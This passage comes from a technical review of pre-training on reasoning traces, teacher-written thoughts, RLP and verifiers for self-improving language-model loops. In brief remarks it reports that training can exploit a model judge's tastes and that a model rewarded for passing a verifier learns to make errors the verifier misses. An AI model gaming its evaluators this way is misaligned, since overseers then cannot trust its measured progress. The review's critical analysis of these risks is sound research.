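Akter and colleagues trained four models with eight billion parameters from scratch, each on a trillion tokens. The baseline was trained only on general text from the web, mathematics and code. For the other three, general text made up 80% of the tokens and reasoning data 20%.

One of these models trained on NVIDIA's 336-billion-token collection, which covers many subjects but has answers of uneven quality that average about 550 tokens. Another trained on a curated set of 1.2 million examples, with traces by strong teacher models that average over 10,000 tokens. The third trained on both. All three models and the baseline then went through supervised fine-tuning on the curated set, followed by reinforcement learning for the baseline and the model trained on both sets.

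| Reasoning data in pre-training | After pre-training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 29.9% | 37.9% |
| Curated set | 55.0% | 37.3% | not tested |
| Large set | 64.1% | 46.7% | not tested |
| Both sets | 64.1% | 51.0% | 56.7% |

The tests became harder after pre-training, so scores can be compared within a column but not between columns. In the base models, the large set raised the mathematics score from 47.2% to 75.6%, while the common-sense reasoning score hardly changed. At the end of training, the model with both sets scored 45.2% on the 2024 AIME and 34.0% on the 2025 exam, while the baseline scored 12.3% and 16.0%.

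Akter and colleagues conclude that the early advantage grows with every stage of post-training. For the four tests that appear at all three stages, the table shows how many points ahead the model with both sets was at each stage.

| Test | After pre-training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 25 | 12 | 9 |
| MATH-500 | 25 | 21 | 15 |
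| MMLU (knowledge, multiple choice) | 4 | 21 | 32 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 11 | 16 | 20 |

The lead shrank in mathematics, partly because scores on the grade-school problems were close to 100%. It grew on MMLU mainly because the baseline fell from 61.7% to 52.1% and then 41.1%. The baseline may have lost knowledge, or its reasoning may not have ended in a usable answer. The lead fell slightly, from 20.8 points to 18.7, across the eight tests common to the last two stages. The lead survived post-training, but the claim that it compounds holds for only some of the tests.

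### Repetition and unequal amounts of reasoning data

The four models used the same number of pre-training tokens, and therefore about the same compute, but very different amounts of reasoning data. Pre-training included 200 billion tokens of it for the three reasoning models. The baseline's only reasoning data came from fine-tuning, which used 4.8 million samples, or roughly 50 billion tokens at 10,000 tokens each. The experiment therefore shows that adding a lot of reasoning data early helps, but not that a fixed amount helps more when it comes early.

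Repetition also differed between the sets. The large set could supply 200 billion tokens without repetition. The curated set contains at least 12 billion tokens, so supplying as many would have taken up to 17 passes through it. Akter and colleagues don't give the number of passes. The pre-training window also held only 8,192 tokens, less than the average curated trace. Either problem could explain why the curated set added only 2.3 points, and both weaken the conclusion that pre-training benefits more from variety than from quality.

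For fine-tuning, the opposite was true, and the curated set worked much better than the large one. They also report a delayed benefit from high-quality data. Adding the curated set to the large one made no difference after pre-training but raised scores by four points after fine-tuning. This is weak evidence for a delayed benefit, because they trained only one model per condition and used the same curated set in fine-tuning.

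To see whether later training could make up the difference, they gave the baseline twice as much fine-tuning data. Its score rose from 29.9% to 34.0%. (They report a rise of 7.4 points, but their starting figure of 26.6% appears to average over different fine-tuning sets.) The baseline still scored 3.3 points below the model pre-trained on the curated set and 17 points below the model pre-trained on both. Most of the 3.3-point gap came from a single programming test, and the baseline was slightly ahead in science.

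Doubling the fine-tuning therefore nearly made up for missing the curated set, but not for missing the large one. However, it added only about 50 billion tokens, a quarter of the reasoning data that the other models saw in pre-training. A decisive test would give the baseline the full 200 billion tokens after pre-training. The result shows that a model can learn from other models' reasoning during pre-training. It doesn't show whether a model can improve by training on its own traces, because none of the models did so.

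### Dividing a budget between facts and traces

NVIDIA chose the 20% share in its experiment rather than deriving it from results. Huang and colleagues studied how the best share depends on the traces, starting with an artificial world of entities and relations. A relation r maps an entity e to another entity, π_r(e), much as "manager of" maps a person to their manager. A fact example contains one such step, while a reasoning trace contains L consecutive steps.

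Every fact appears in the single-fact examples, but only a fraction p also appears in traces. In the test, the model must follow chains that use the remaining facts. This measures whether it can reason with facts it has learned only in isolation.

Let β be the share of training weight on single facts. For a simplified one-layer model trained for a fixed time, the gain on the test is approximately proportional to

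β · (1 − β) · (β + (1 − β)/(pL))

The first factor appears because the model can learn the tested facts only from single-fact examples. The factor 1 − β appears because only traces teach the model to apply a fact at a later step. The last factor measures how well the model knows the facts that appear in traces. It needs this knowledge before it can learn from the later steps. Single-fact examples contribute β to this knowledge, and traces contribute (1 − β)/(pL).

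A trace's training weight is spread over L steps, so a longer trace does less to teach the facts. More of them then have to come from single-fact examples. Huang and colleagues also point out that a longer trace uses up more of a fixed token budget. Setting z = pL, the best share is

β* = 1 / (2 − z + √(z² − z + 1))

If traces cover half of the facts, the best share of the weight for data other than traces is 50% with two steps per trace, 58% with four and 62% with eight. This share never exceeds two thirds, so traces always make up at least a third of the weight. If four-step traces cover only a quarter of the facts, the best share for the other data falls from 58% to 50%.

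A more realistic one-layer model broadly followed these predictions, except in two cases where several mixtures worked almost equally well. In a written task about relationships among 32 people, the best share of facts was also larger for four-step questions than for two- or three-step questions. Programs can generate all the traces in such artificial worlds, so no stronger teacher is involved.

Huang and colleagues then trained a 150-million-parameter version of Olmo 3 on ten billion tokens of mathematics. They mixed FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, with 277 million tokens of solved problems. The table shows the average prediction loss on solutions to grade-school problems, where lower is better.

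| Share of solved problems | Passes through the solved problems | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.785 |
| 10% | about 4 | 1.613 |
| 20% | about 7 | 1.608 |
| 50% | about 18 | 1.768 |
| 100% | about 36 | 7.513 |

The best share happened to be the one NVIDIA used. But the solved problems were repeated more often as their share grew, and the very poor result at 100% comes from memorising a small collection. A developer with more traces might do best with a larger share. The experiment tests the theory only loosely, because web pages contain derivations as well as facts. It also used existing solutions instead of ones the small model generated.

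Another experiment kept the solved problems at 20% of all tokens and changed when they first appeared. The loss was 1.744 when they were used from the start, 1.771 when they were introduced after 40% of training, 1.853 after 60%, and 2.411 after 80%, which left only solved problems for the rest of training. Huang and colleagues recommend starting immediately, but a moderate delay raised the loss only slightly. A data loop could therefore add new traces in mid-training instead of repeating all of pre-training.

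### Adding thoughts to ordinary text

Wang and colleagues at Microsoft used a small distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, to write out the thoughts an expert might have about each document. They placed the thoughts t after the document d and trained on the combined text [d; t] with the usual next-token objective. Because the thoughts come after the document, they can't help the model predict it, but they go through its difficult parts again in smaller steps. The thoughts tend to be longer for mathematics and physics, so training automatically uses more compute on those subjects.

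Two models with eight billion parameters were trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, one on ordinary text and one on text with thoughts. The thoughts took up about two thirds of the tokens, so the second model's training data included only about a third as many documents. Both models were then fine-tuned on the same 350,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1.

| Test | Ordinary text | With thoughts |
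|---|---|---|
| Average of five tests, before fine-tuning | 26.2% | 43.9% |
| Grade-school mathematics, before fine-tuning | 19.2% | 50.1% |
| MATH-500, after fine-tuning | 33.8% | 82.4% |
| AIME 2024, after fine-tuning | 1.0% | 35.2% |

These are very large gains, and fine-tuning didn't remove them. But the teacher scored 53.2% on the same AIME, so the student was learning from a much stronger model. The equal token budgets also don't count the compute the teacher used to write the thoughts.

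In a smaller run, Wang and colleagues simulated a data shortage by limiting the original text to ten billion tokens and the training budget to 40 billion. The ordinary model trained on the text four times and improved slowly or not at all towards the end, especially in mathematics. The model trained on text with added thoughts went through each document once and kept improving. Generated thoughts were therefore a better use of the budget than repetition. However, the teacher had been trained on far more than those ten billion tokens, so the run doesn't show that a laboratory with a fixed stock of text could get the same benefit without such a teacher.

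They also trained three open models on a further 100 billion tokens of text with thoughts, then fine-tuned them. The three-billion-parameter Llama model scored 18.6% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 5.8% when it was only fine-tuned. The seven-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 57.5%, compared with 50.5%. Some of the gain may come from training on 100 billion extra tokens of any kind, rather than from the thoughts.

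The larger Qwen model beat the model that wrote the thoughts on nine of ten tests, but this doesn't clearly show a student overtaking its teacher, as a data loop requires. The fine-tuning examples came from the full DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model than the one that wrote the thoughts. With this fine-tuning alone, the Qwen model already beat the writer of the thoughts on five of the ten tests.

Tan and colleagues at Meta inserted thoughts between passages of text, so that each thought can help with the passage that follows it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b chose the positions and wrote the thoughts for web pages and mathematical text. Llama-3-8B first learned to reproduce the text with the thoughts included. It then wrote its own thoughts and continuations, and gpt-oss-120b rewarded continuations that matched the original closely enough. The table gives average scores on four mathematics tests and one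 science test, before and after reinforcement learning on problems with known answers.

| Mid-training of Llama-3-8B | Tokens | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| Original text | 10.5 billion | 10.0% | 16.5% |
| Text with thoughts | 10.5 billion | 22.2% | 34.8% |
| Text with thoughts, then rewarded thoughts | 11 billion | 33.9% | 38.4% |

Inserting thoughts more than doubled the final score compared with training on the original text. The reward stage added 11.7 points before post-training but only 3.6 after it, so ordinary reinforcement learning could provide most of the same benefit. The teacher that wrote the thoughts and judged the continuations was about 15 times as large as the student.

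The same method barely improved Qwen3-8B, which was much better at mathematics to begin with. Training on text with inserted thoughts lowered its average score from 59.0% to 42.9%, and the reward stage only brought it back to 59.5%. These averages are recalculated from the model's individual scores, which don't match the printed averages. A teacher's thoughts evidently help most when the student's earlier training contained little reasoning, which is a bad sign for a loop whose students are supposed to keep improving.

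### Judging continuations during pre-training

Meta's other experiment replaced next-token prediction with a choice between whole continuations. The training program splits a document into a beginning and the next 128 tokens. The candidates are the original continuation, a stronger model's rewrite of it, and up to 16 attempts by the model being trained. A judge compares them, and training makes the best more likely and the worst less likely. Early on, the judge mostly prefers the original or the rewrite, but the model's own attempts win more often as it improves.

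The rewriter was used to turn unsafe passages into safe ones while leaving the unsafe beginning in place. This teaches the model to continue safely from unsafe text, which it could not learn if developers removed such documents. The experiments on quality and factual accuracy used a judge but no rewriter.

Tan and colleagues continued training a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama model for 2,000 steps. They measured quality by how often the judge preferred the new model's text to the original Llama's, so 50% means no change. The model trained for quality won 86.3% of comparisons, compared with 49.0% for a model that continued ordinary pre-training. Training for accuracy raised a combined factuality score from 42.3% to 57.6%, and training for safety raised a safety score from 76.9% to 91.1%.

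The quality result is less impressive than it looks because gpt-oss-120b judged both the training and the test with the same instructions, so the model may have learned to produce text that this judge rates highly. On standard tests with fixed answers, the average rose only from 47.6% to 50.8%. The safety run is stronger evidence because it used different judges, a fine-tuned Llama for training and gpt-oss-120b for the test, and the model still won 73.6% of quality comparisons on ordinary text.

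Models trained from scratch with one attempt per passage also improved. Their win rate against the original Llama rose from 1.3% with ordinary pre-training to 32.4%, and their safety score from 85.2% to 97.5%. Without the judge, continued pre-training on a single attempt per passage led the model to produce meaningless strings of words, which scored 99.5% for safety and 2.0% for quality.

Tan and colleagues call the method self-improving because the judge could be the previous generation of the same model. But in these experiments the judge had six to 86 times as many parameters as the student. They argue that the gains are more than distillation because the small model trained for safety outperformed the eight-billion-parameter Llama base model. But the judge was a version of that base model that had been trained further, partly to recognise unsafe text, so the comparison doesn't rule out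 distillation.

### Rewarding thoughts without a teacher

RLP, short for reinforcement learning pre-training, comes closest to a model improving on its own output. Before predicting a token x_t, the model writes a thought c. The reward is

r(c) = log p(x_t | context, c) − log p̄(x_t | context)

Here p is the model's probability for the real next token after the thought, and p̄ is the probability that an older copy of the model gives that token without the thought. If p̄ is 10% and p is 40%, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39. A thought that makes the real token less likely gets a negative reward. Averaged over the tokens that could follow, the reward equals the reduction in prediction loss, the same loss that ordinary pre-training minimizes.

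The older copy is a running average that moves 0.1% of the way towards the current model after each step. If it were identical to the current model, the reward would shrink towards zero and encourage useless strategies. If it never changed, it would soon be too different for a fair comparison.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues sampled 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens at a position in a document and trained the model to make those with above-average rewards more likely. This takes a lot of compute, so they did it at only one randomly chosen token per document.

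| Model and training | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, no further pre-training | 30.3% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary training on 1 billion tokens | 30.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, RLP on the same tokens | 36.0% | 42.5% |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B, ordinary training to 20 trillion tokens | 42.8% | 65.3% |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B, RLP on 250 million tokens after 19.8 trillion | 61.3% | 68.1% |

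Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that RLP gave the larger base model an advantage of 18.5 points, a 43% relative gain, but post-training reduced that advantage to 2.8 points. When they sampled four answers per science question and averaged the results, the model without RLP was ahead, by 66.9% to 64.8%.

Writing thoughts takes a lot of compute, so they also compared the methods using about the same compute for each. RLP on 170 million tokens raised the small Qwen model's average from 34.2% to 43.4%. Ordinary training on six billion tokens from the same source, 35 times as many, raised it to 38.0%. This is good evidence that the gain before post-training doesn't come only from using more compute.

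RLP checked the model's thoughts against the real text, so no stronger model wrote or judged them. Some of the training text contained reasoning by other models, but academic papers, textbooks and web pages gave similar gains. Of these experiments, RLP therefore best supports the claim that a model can improve by training on its own output. The strict form of that claim requires the model to do better even when answers are equally long, and accuracy alone doesn't show whether it would. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also ran the method only once per model, so they did not test whether gains continue over repeated rounds. Other approaches use no natural text and have models invent their own problems.

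### Opening words that switch reasoning on

Several of these gains were much larger before post-training than after it. A likely explanation is that base models can score much higher when their answers begin with certain tokens. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) supplied the first two tokens of an answer and let the model write the rest. When the first token was a full stop and two line breaks and the second was "Okay", the base version of Olmo-3-7B scored 78% on MATH-500, up from 42%. A version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75%. Starting with "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B's score from 72% to 87%.

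They found these openings without using correct answers. For 30 training problems, they listed 20 openings that the model was already likely to write, then chose the one that led to the most agreement among its repeated answers. The openings lengthened Olmo's answers from an average of 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but length doesn't explain the gain. Some other openings produced even longer answers with lower accuracy, and "Okay" also helped when all answers had the same token limit.

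Reinforcement learning taught the models to use the same openings. In Olmo, it increased the probability of the opening from 14% to 65%, and the models before and after reinforcement learning differed most in their first two tokens. After that, they mostly made similar predictions from the same text, so much of what looked like a new ability to reason was a greater tendency to start reasoning.

The habit comes from the training data. "Okay" is the first word of 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo 3's mid-training mixture. To test whether this was the cause, Wang, Dravid and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a ten-billion-token version of the mixture and repeated mid-training. With "Chicken" as the opening word, the model trained on the original mixture scored 2.4% on MATH-500, while the model trained on the edited mixture scored 37.2%. The word had led the original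 model to invent a problem about chicken nuggets.

"Okay" still worked as a trigger after the edit, probably because the model had learned the association before mid-training, but the model almost never wrote it unprompted any more. A model can therefore have an ability, and even a reliable trigger for it, without either showing up in its ordinary benchmark score.

In Meta's experiment, the base model Llama-3-8B solved 1.2% of the grade-school problems before further training. Wang, Yang and colleagues measured 47.0% for the closely related Llama-3.1-8B with five worked examples in the prompt. Meta's low starting score must therefore owe a lot to how the model answered rather than to what it could work out, and some of the large improvement from inserted thoughts probably reflects a change in how it answered.

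RLP may have had a similar effect. It raised Nemotron-Nano's score on the knowledge test MMLU from 54.1% to 78.8% with only 250 million tokens, too little text to teach the model that many facts. Ordinary post-training brought the comparison model to 73.6%. The model evidently had most of the knowledge already and needed to learn to use it.

The habit of beginning by reasoning is a less likely explanation for differences that remain after fine-tuning on long traces, which teaches every model to do this. In Microsoft's experiment, the model pre-trained on ordinary text solved only 1% of the 2024 AIME after fine-tuning on 350,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1, against 35.2% for the model whose pre-training data also included thoughts. The baseline in NVIDIA's trillion-token comparison also remained far behind after the same fine-tuning. In both cases, though, the additional ability came from other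 models' reasoning. A model that improves only by learning to start with "Okay" can make that gain only once, so repeating the process would not improve it further.

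## Verifiers and new problems as sources of new information

A training loop needs new information to keep improving each round, and a common objection is that a model's own output contains none.

### The objection, premise by premise

Let W be the state of the world, M₀ the current model and M₁ its successor. The objection then runs as follows.

1. Whatever M₀ knows about W came from its training data and is now stored in its parameters.
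2. M₀'s output depends only on those parameters, the prompts and some random numbers, and neither the prompts nor the random numbers contain news about W.
3. M₁ learns only from M₀ and its output.
4. Processing a message can't add information about its source.
5. M₁ therefore knows no more about W than M₀ did.
6. A model that knows no more can't be better.

Premise 4 is a theorem, the data-processing inequality. Here it gives I(W; M₁) ≤ I(W; M₀), where I(W; M) is the number of bits by which knowing M reduces the uncertainty about W. The model's own voting, editing and filtering all count as processing. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) raise this objection themselves and accept that self-improvement can't create information the model lacks.

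Premise 6 is false for anything a model could work out but hasn't, and premise 3 is false whenever something outside the model supplies the problems or judges the answers.

### What a model can work out

The number 8,051 is the product of two primes. Anyone who can multiply has enough information to find them, and because the number determines its factors, the answer adds no information in the information-theoretic sense. Most people still have to search, and may notice that 8,051 = 90² − 7², which gives 83 × 97. A single multiplication confirms it. Someone who practises on many such numbers learns to try differences of squares early and becomes faster without learning any new fact about the world.

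Standard information theory doesn't account for this improvement because it ignores limits on computation. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) proposes a measure of information for learners with limited compute. Such a learner can describe data by storing a model of it, plus whatever the model fails to predict. Epiplexity is the size of the model in the shortest such description that the learner can compute. Random bytes have almost no epiplexity because there is no pattern to store, and simple repetition has little because the pattern is short. The area between a training run's loss curve and its final loss gives a rough estimate of epiplexity.

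Finzi and colleagues' main example is AlphaZero, which learned board games from the rules alone. The rules and the training program are short, so by classical theory, the trained network contains almost no information, even though it plays at a superhuman level. A player with unlimited compute would need only the rules, but a player with limited compute benefits from the patterns that self-play reveals. They caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, and that this structure may not help with a given task.

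Huang, Block and colleagues describe self-improvement in language models as making "hidden knowledge" easier to reach. Computing the probability a model assigns to a given response is easy, but finding its most probable response can be intractable. They sampled 50 responses per question and kept the most probable one. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. Fine-tuning some of the models on the selected responses also improved them, so training captured some of the benefit of the search.

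As in expert iteration, sampling has to find good responses before training can strengthen them. The method also relies on the model being more confident when it is right. If the model is confidently wrong, training would strengthen the mistake.

### What has to come from outside

A model cannot work out by reasoning alone who won an election held after its training data ended, or how patients responded to a new drug. A verifier with access to such a fact can supply it. Suppose the answer is one of 1,000 equally likely names, and a program with the official record checks the model's guesses. Once the program accepts a guess, the training data contains about ten bits of information that the model didn't have. That information came from the record, and the model would have got it much faster by reading the record. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, and for a model that succeeds in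 2% of attempts, it carries 0.14 bits on average.

In mathematics, a verifier such as a proof checker performs a calculation that the model does unreliably. Its verdict follows from the rules of logic, so the model could in principle have reached it alone. A second language model trained on much the same text can also make up for reasoning errors, but it can't confirm a fact that neither model has seen.

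*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a closed loop which only matches its own distribution doesn't improve anything, but accepts that conservation of information sets only a ceiling. Its central requirement is that the system keep "channels through which its own current model can be proved wrong". A proof checker or a laboratory instrument provides such a channel, but a model grading itself from memory hardly does.

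Access to outside information doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. *Feedback Friction* (2025) gave models high-quality feedback on their answers over several attempts, but their accuracy consistently levelled off below what the feedback should have made possible. The experiment only tested revision at test time, so training on the corrected answers might work better.

### What different verifiers certify

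The table lists common verifiers from the strongest guarantee to the weakest.

| Verifier | What acceptance certifies | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | every step follows from the axioms | the formal statement may differ from the intended problem |
| Unit tests | the program gives the expected output on the tested inputs | other inputs, or the expected outputs themselves |
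| Known final answer | the answer matches the key | the reasoning, or the key |
| Rubric (a list of marking criteria) | the response meets the criteria, in the marker's judgement | anything the criteria leave out, and the marker's errors |
| Model judge without a rubric | another model rates the response highly | anything that the judge overlooks or likes for bad reasons |

Unit tests are only as reliable as the process used to write them. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) built programming problems, including the tests, entirely from model output. For each test input, they ran several candidate programs and took the most common output as correct. They then chose the program that did best on half of the tests, with more weight on difficult ones, and checked it on the other half. People who audited 150 of the problems found that 87.3% of the chosen programs and 87.3% of the test outputs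 were correct. About one in eight of each was still wrong after two rounds of checking, partly because several candidate programs can make the same mistake, which can make a wrong output the most common one.

Checking the solutions still helped. A seven-billion-parameter student model scored 53.4% on a programming benchmark after training on checked solutions to 64,000 problems, compared with 47.0% after training on unchecked solutions.

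Checking a model's final answer against a known one reveals little about how the model reached it. A model asked to simplify 16/64 might cancel the two sixes and write 1/4, which is correct. The same method turns 13/39 into 1/9, when the answer is 1/3. A filter that checks only final answers would add the first trace to the training data even though its method is invalid. Chandra and colleagues found real examples of invalid reasoning among traces with correct answers.

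Multiple-choice questions make lucky guesses common. If a model can solve 5% of a set of four-option questions and guesses on the rest, it gets about 29% right, but only about one in six of those correct answers comes from solving the question. Asking for a number or a written expression instead makes lucky guesses rarer, and giving the model several versions of a problem exposes methods that work only by accident.

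A rubric can bring in outside knowledge if an expert writes it. A doctor might list the drug interactions that a good answer must mention, so the grader only has to check for them. Without such a list, a model judge has to rely on its own knowledge and taste, which training can exploit, as may have happened in Meta's pre-training experiment.

### Why harder problems need stricter verifiers

Even when a verifier is right most of the time, a large share of the solutions it accepts can be wrong. If a model makes 10,000 attempts at a hard problem and 2% are correct, a verifier that accepts 95% of correct attempts and 2% of wrong ones will accept 190 correct solutions and 196 wrong ones.

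- Of the 200 correct attempts, it accepts 190.
- Of the 9,800 wrong attempts, it accepts 196.

The accepted set contains 386 traces, and only 190 of them, or 49%, are correct. In general, if a share s of attempts is correct and the verifier accepts a share a of correct attempts and a share f of wrong ones, then

share of accepted traces that are correct = a·s / (a·s + f·(1 − s))

The next table keeps a at 95% and varies the difficulty of the problem.

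| Attempts that are correct | Correct share of accepted traces if f = 2% | Highest f that makes 95% of them correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 5% |
| 10% | 84% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 49% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.005% |

A verifier that produces clean data on easy problems produces mostly errors on the hardest ones. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the verifier can accept no more than one in 20,000 wrong attempts for 95% of the accepted data to be correct. A proof checker can meet that standard, but it would be hard for test suites like those in X-Coder, and a model judge almost certainly can't.

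This is a particular difficulty for a loop, which is meant to move on to problems the last model rarely solved. How much the errors matter depends on the task. Chandra and colleagues found that wrong traces were much more harmful for arithmetic puzzles than for grade-school mathematics.

Adding a second verifier with the rates above would raise the correct share from 49% to 98% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Verifiers that share training data or methods also share mistakes, so the real improvement is smaller. The value of f also changes during training, because a model rewarded for getting past a verifier learns to make the errors that the verifier misses. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists flawed feedback and the distortions from optimising against it as separate failure modes.

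### The generation-verification gap

If no outside verifier exists, the model can try to judge its own answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much that helps. They define the generation-verification gap between a generator f and a verifier g as

gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

where J is average accuracy. In the example above, filtering raises the share of correct answers from 2% to 49%, so the gap is 47 points. When a model judges itself, f and g are the same model, and the gap is the most that one round of training can gain if the student does no more than reproduce the filtered answers.

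Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per question from base models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model then judged its own answers, for example by reasoning about an answer and scoring it out of ten. On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained nothing from this. For larger models, the gain as a share of the remaining room for improvement grew with pre-training compute. With Qwen2-72B, three ways of asking for a verdict gave gains of 2.1 to 2.5 points separately. Keeping only answers that passed all three raised the gain to 3.7 points, much less than independent judgements would bring.

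The gap depended heavily on the task. Qwen2 models answered up to 41% of trivia questions correctly, but filtering always added less than one percentage point. Song and colleagues suggest that recognising the right answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution is easier than finding one, filtering added 17 percentage points to Qwen2-72B's 9% accuracy. The smaller Qwen2 models gained almost nothing, so a task that is easy to check in theory can still be too hard for a particular model to check.

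They then repeated the cycle of answering, judging and training with Qwen1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all sizes. The models' answers had improved, but the models could no longer pick out the errors that remained. In a separate comparison across models with a fixed verifier, the gap was also smaller for better generators, whose mistakes are harder to spot. Self-judgement thus improved with more pre-training but did not keep up with generation when the models trained on their own selected answers.

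Those models dated from 2023 and 2024 and wrote short answers, and current reasoning models may judge themselves better. Later work still supports the same conclusion. In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) model the course of training using the gap between a model's ability to solve problems and its ability to verify solutions. They fit their equations to experiments to estimate where improvement will stop. They also found that a limited amount of external data helps about equally whether it is added early or late.

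In R-Zero, a 2025 system, a model writes questions and uses the most common of its own answers to each one as the answer key. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin et al., 2025) reports that the share of correct keys fell from 79% to 63%, and that R-Zero's performance got worse after three or four rounds. Harder questions may explain part of the fall in correct keys, but the model still trained on a growing share of wrong answers.

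*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) says the empirical consensus is that current self-improvement saturates and internal verification is fragile. This is a fair description of models that judge themselves, but it is too broad if it also covers loops with proof checkers or program tests, because those verifiers don't depend on the model's judgement.

### Facts that a model recognises but can't recall

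The trivia result may be less general than it looks. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight models 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, with each fact stated in ten differently worded sentences. After each pass, they tested whether the models could supply the fact and, separately, whether they could accept the right answer and reject a plausible wrong one. All the model families learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it. For a time, some models recognised facts at rates well above chance while recalling almost none.

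Further training on unrelated facts made recall collapse, while recognition declined more slowly. So a model may still be partly able to use a fact when judging answers, even if it can no longer produce that fact itself.

This doesn't contradict Song and colleagues, who had the models filter their own answers. A model's own wrong answers are the ones it finds most likely, so they are probably harder for it to reject than wrong answers from someone else. And if the model almost never recalls the right answer, being better at judging answers helps little because there are few right ones to select. Repeated sampling might help with half-learned facts, but it can't help with facts that were never in the training data.

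Self-judgement is also less reliable for facts that change. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an answer in the training sentences, the models began giving the new answer but continued to accept the old one. People writing about a new prime minister rarely add that earlier statements about the old one are out of date. A model that relies on memory to filter synthetic text could therefore let both versions through.

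GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed similar patterns on share-index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. When a result had little coverage, the models could neither recall nor recognise it. With more coverage they could recognise it, and with the most they could also recall it. The models never fully reached this last stage with lottery numbers, even recent ones.

### Problems that a model writes for itself

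Even a good verifier is useless without problems to apply it to. Any fixed set of problems becomes too easy as a model improves, so developers have begun to train models to write new ones.

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one language model both proposed and solved programming tasks. Each task starts from a program, an input and the output the program produces. The model has to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that would give a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples. A Python interpreter runs each proposed program to make sure it works and gives the same result twice, and later checks the solution. The process started from a single program that returned its input unchanged.

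If the model solves a proposed task in a share r of its attempts, the proposer's reward is 1 − r, except that the reward is 0 when r is 0. The reward is therefore 0.875 for a task that the model solves once in eight attempts, and 0 for a task that is impossible or that it always solves.

This training raised the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Coder model's average on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2% to 50.4%. The best comparable model trained on human-made problems scored 48.6%. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the average rose by 15.2 points even though every training task was about code. Gains grew with the size of the Qwen model, from 5.7 points with three billion parameters to 13.2 with 14 billion.

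The "zero" in the title refers only to the data added in this stage. The Qwen models had already been pre-trained on a lot of code and mathematics, and this training may have made their existing ability easier to use. Llama-3.1-8B, which started with a much lower score, gained only 3.2 points. Running programs in the interpreter provides good practice in reasoning but is not a good source of facts.

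### Problems from documents

In SPICE, which Liu and colleagues built at Meta, a model reads a passage and writes a question whose answer is in it. The same model then tries to answer the question eight times without seeing the passage. The reward for the question is highest when half of the attempts succeed. It falls to 0.37 when seven of eight succeed and to 0.04 when all succeed or all fail. The passages came from 20,000 documents, some mathematical and some on general subjects, with no questions attached.

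The questions became harder during training. From a passage about the scale of the solar system, the model first wrote a question about the Moon's diameter. Later, it wrote one about how far away a star must be for an alien moon of a certain size and distance to cover it exactly. To test question writing and solving separately, Liu and colleagues paired each role with a fixed, earlier version of the other. The fixed solver's success rate fell from 55% to 35% as the questions improved, and the success rate on the fixed question writer's questions rose from 55% to 85% as the solver improved.

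SPICE raised the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model's average score on 11 tests from 35.8% to 44.9%. In an ablation, which repeats an experiment with one component removed, the average was 43.9% with documents and 40.7% without them. More than half of the improvement therefore came without any outside text, and the documents added about three points. The rule for rewarding questions mattered at least as much, since replacing it with Absolute Zero's rule lowered the score from 44.9% to 40.7%.

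The documents made the most difference outside mathematics. The next table shows the same Qwen3 model's average scores on seven mathematics tests and on four tests of science, general knowledge and reasoning. The averages in the first three rows are calculated from the individual test scores.

| Source of training problems | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 40.3% | 27.9% |
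| The model alone (R-Zero) | 45.0% | 29.9% |
| The model and a code interpreter (Absolute Zero) | 46.4% | 30.8% |
| SPICE, mathematical documents | 53.4% | 29.8% |
| SPICE, general documents | 44.4% | 37.0% |
| SPICE, both | 50.6% | 35.0% |

Training on questions from mathematical documents added 13 points in mathematics but only two in other subjects. Training on questions from general documents added nine points in other subjects and four in mathematics. Branwen doubted that training on one kind of task would improve performance on different ones, and here it did so only a little. But the nine-point gain is good evidence that self-generated problems can work outside mathematics and code if the answers come from text.

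All of these tests have answers that a program or a model can mark as right or wrong, so the results don't measure performance on essays or strategic advice. The answer keys can also be wrong, because the model extracts them from the documents itself and may misread a passage, or the passage may contain an error. Liu and colleagues produced the results for the competing methods, R-Zero and Absolute Zero, themselves, though they used the published code.

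### More problems or more solutions

With a limited budget, a developer has to choose between collecting new problems and collecting more solutions to existing ones. Wu and colleagues compared these options using 64,000 training examples in each case. Training on one solution to each of 64,000 problems worked better than training on four solutions to each of 16,000, which worked better than training on eight solutions to each of 8,000.

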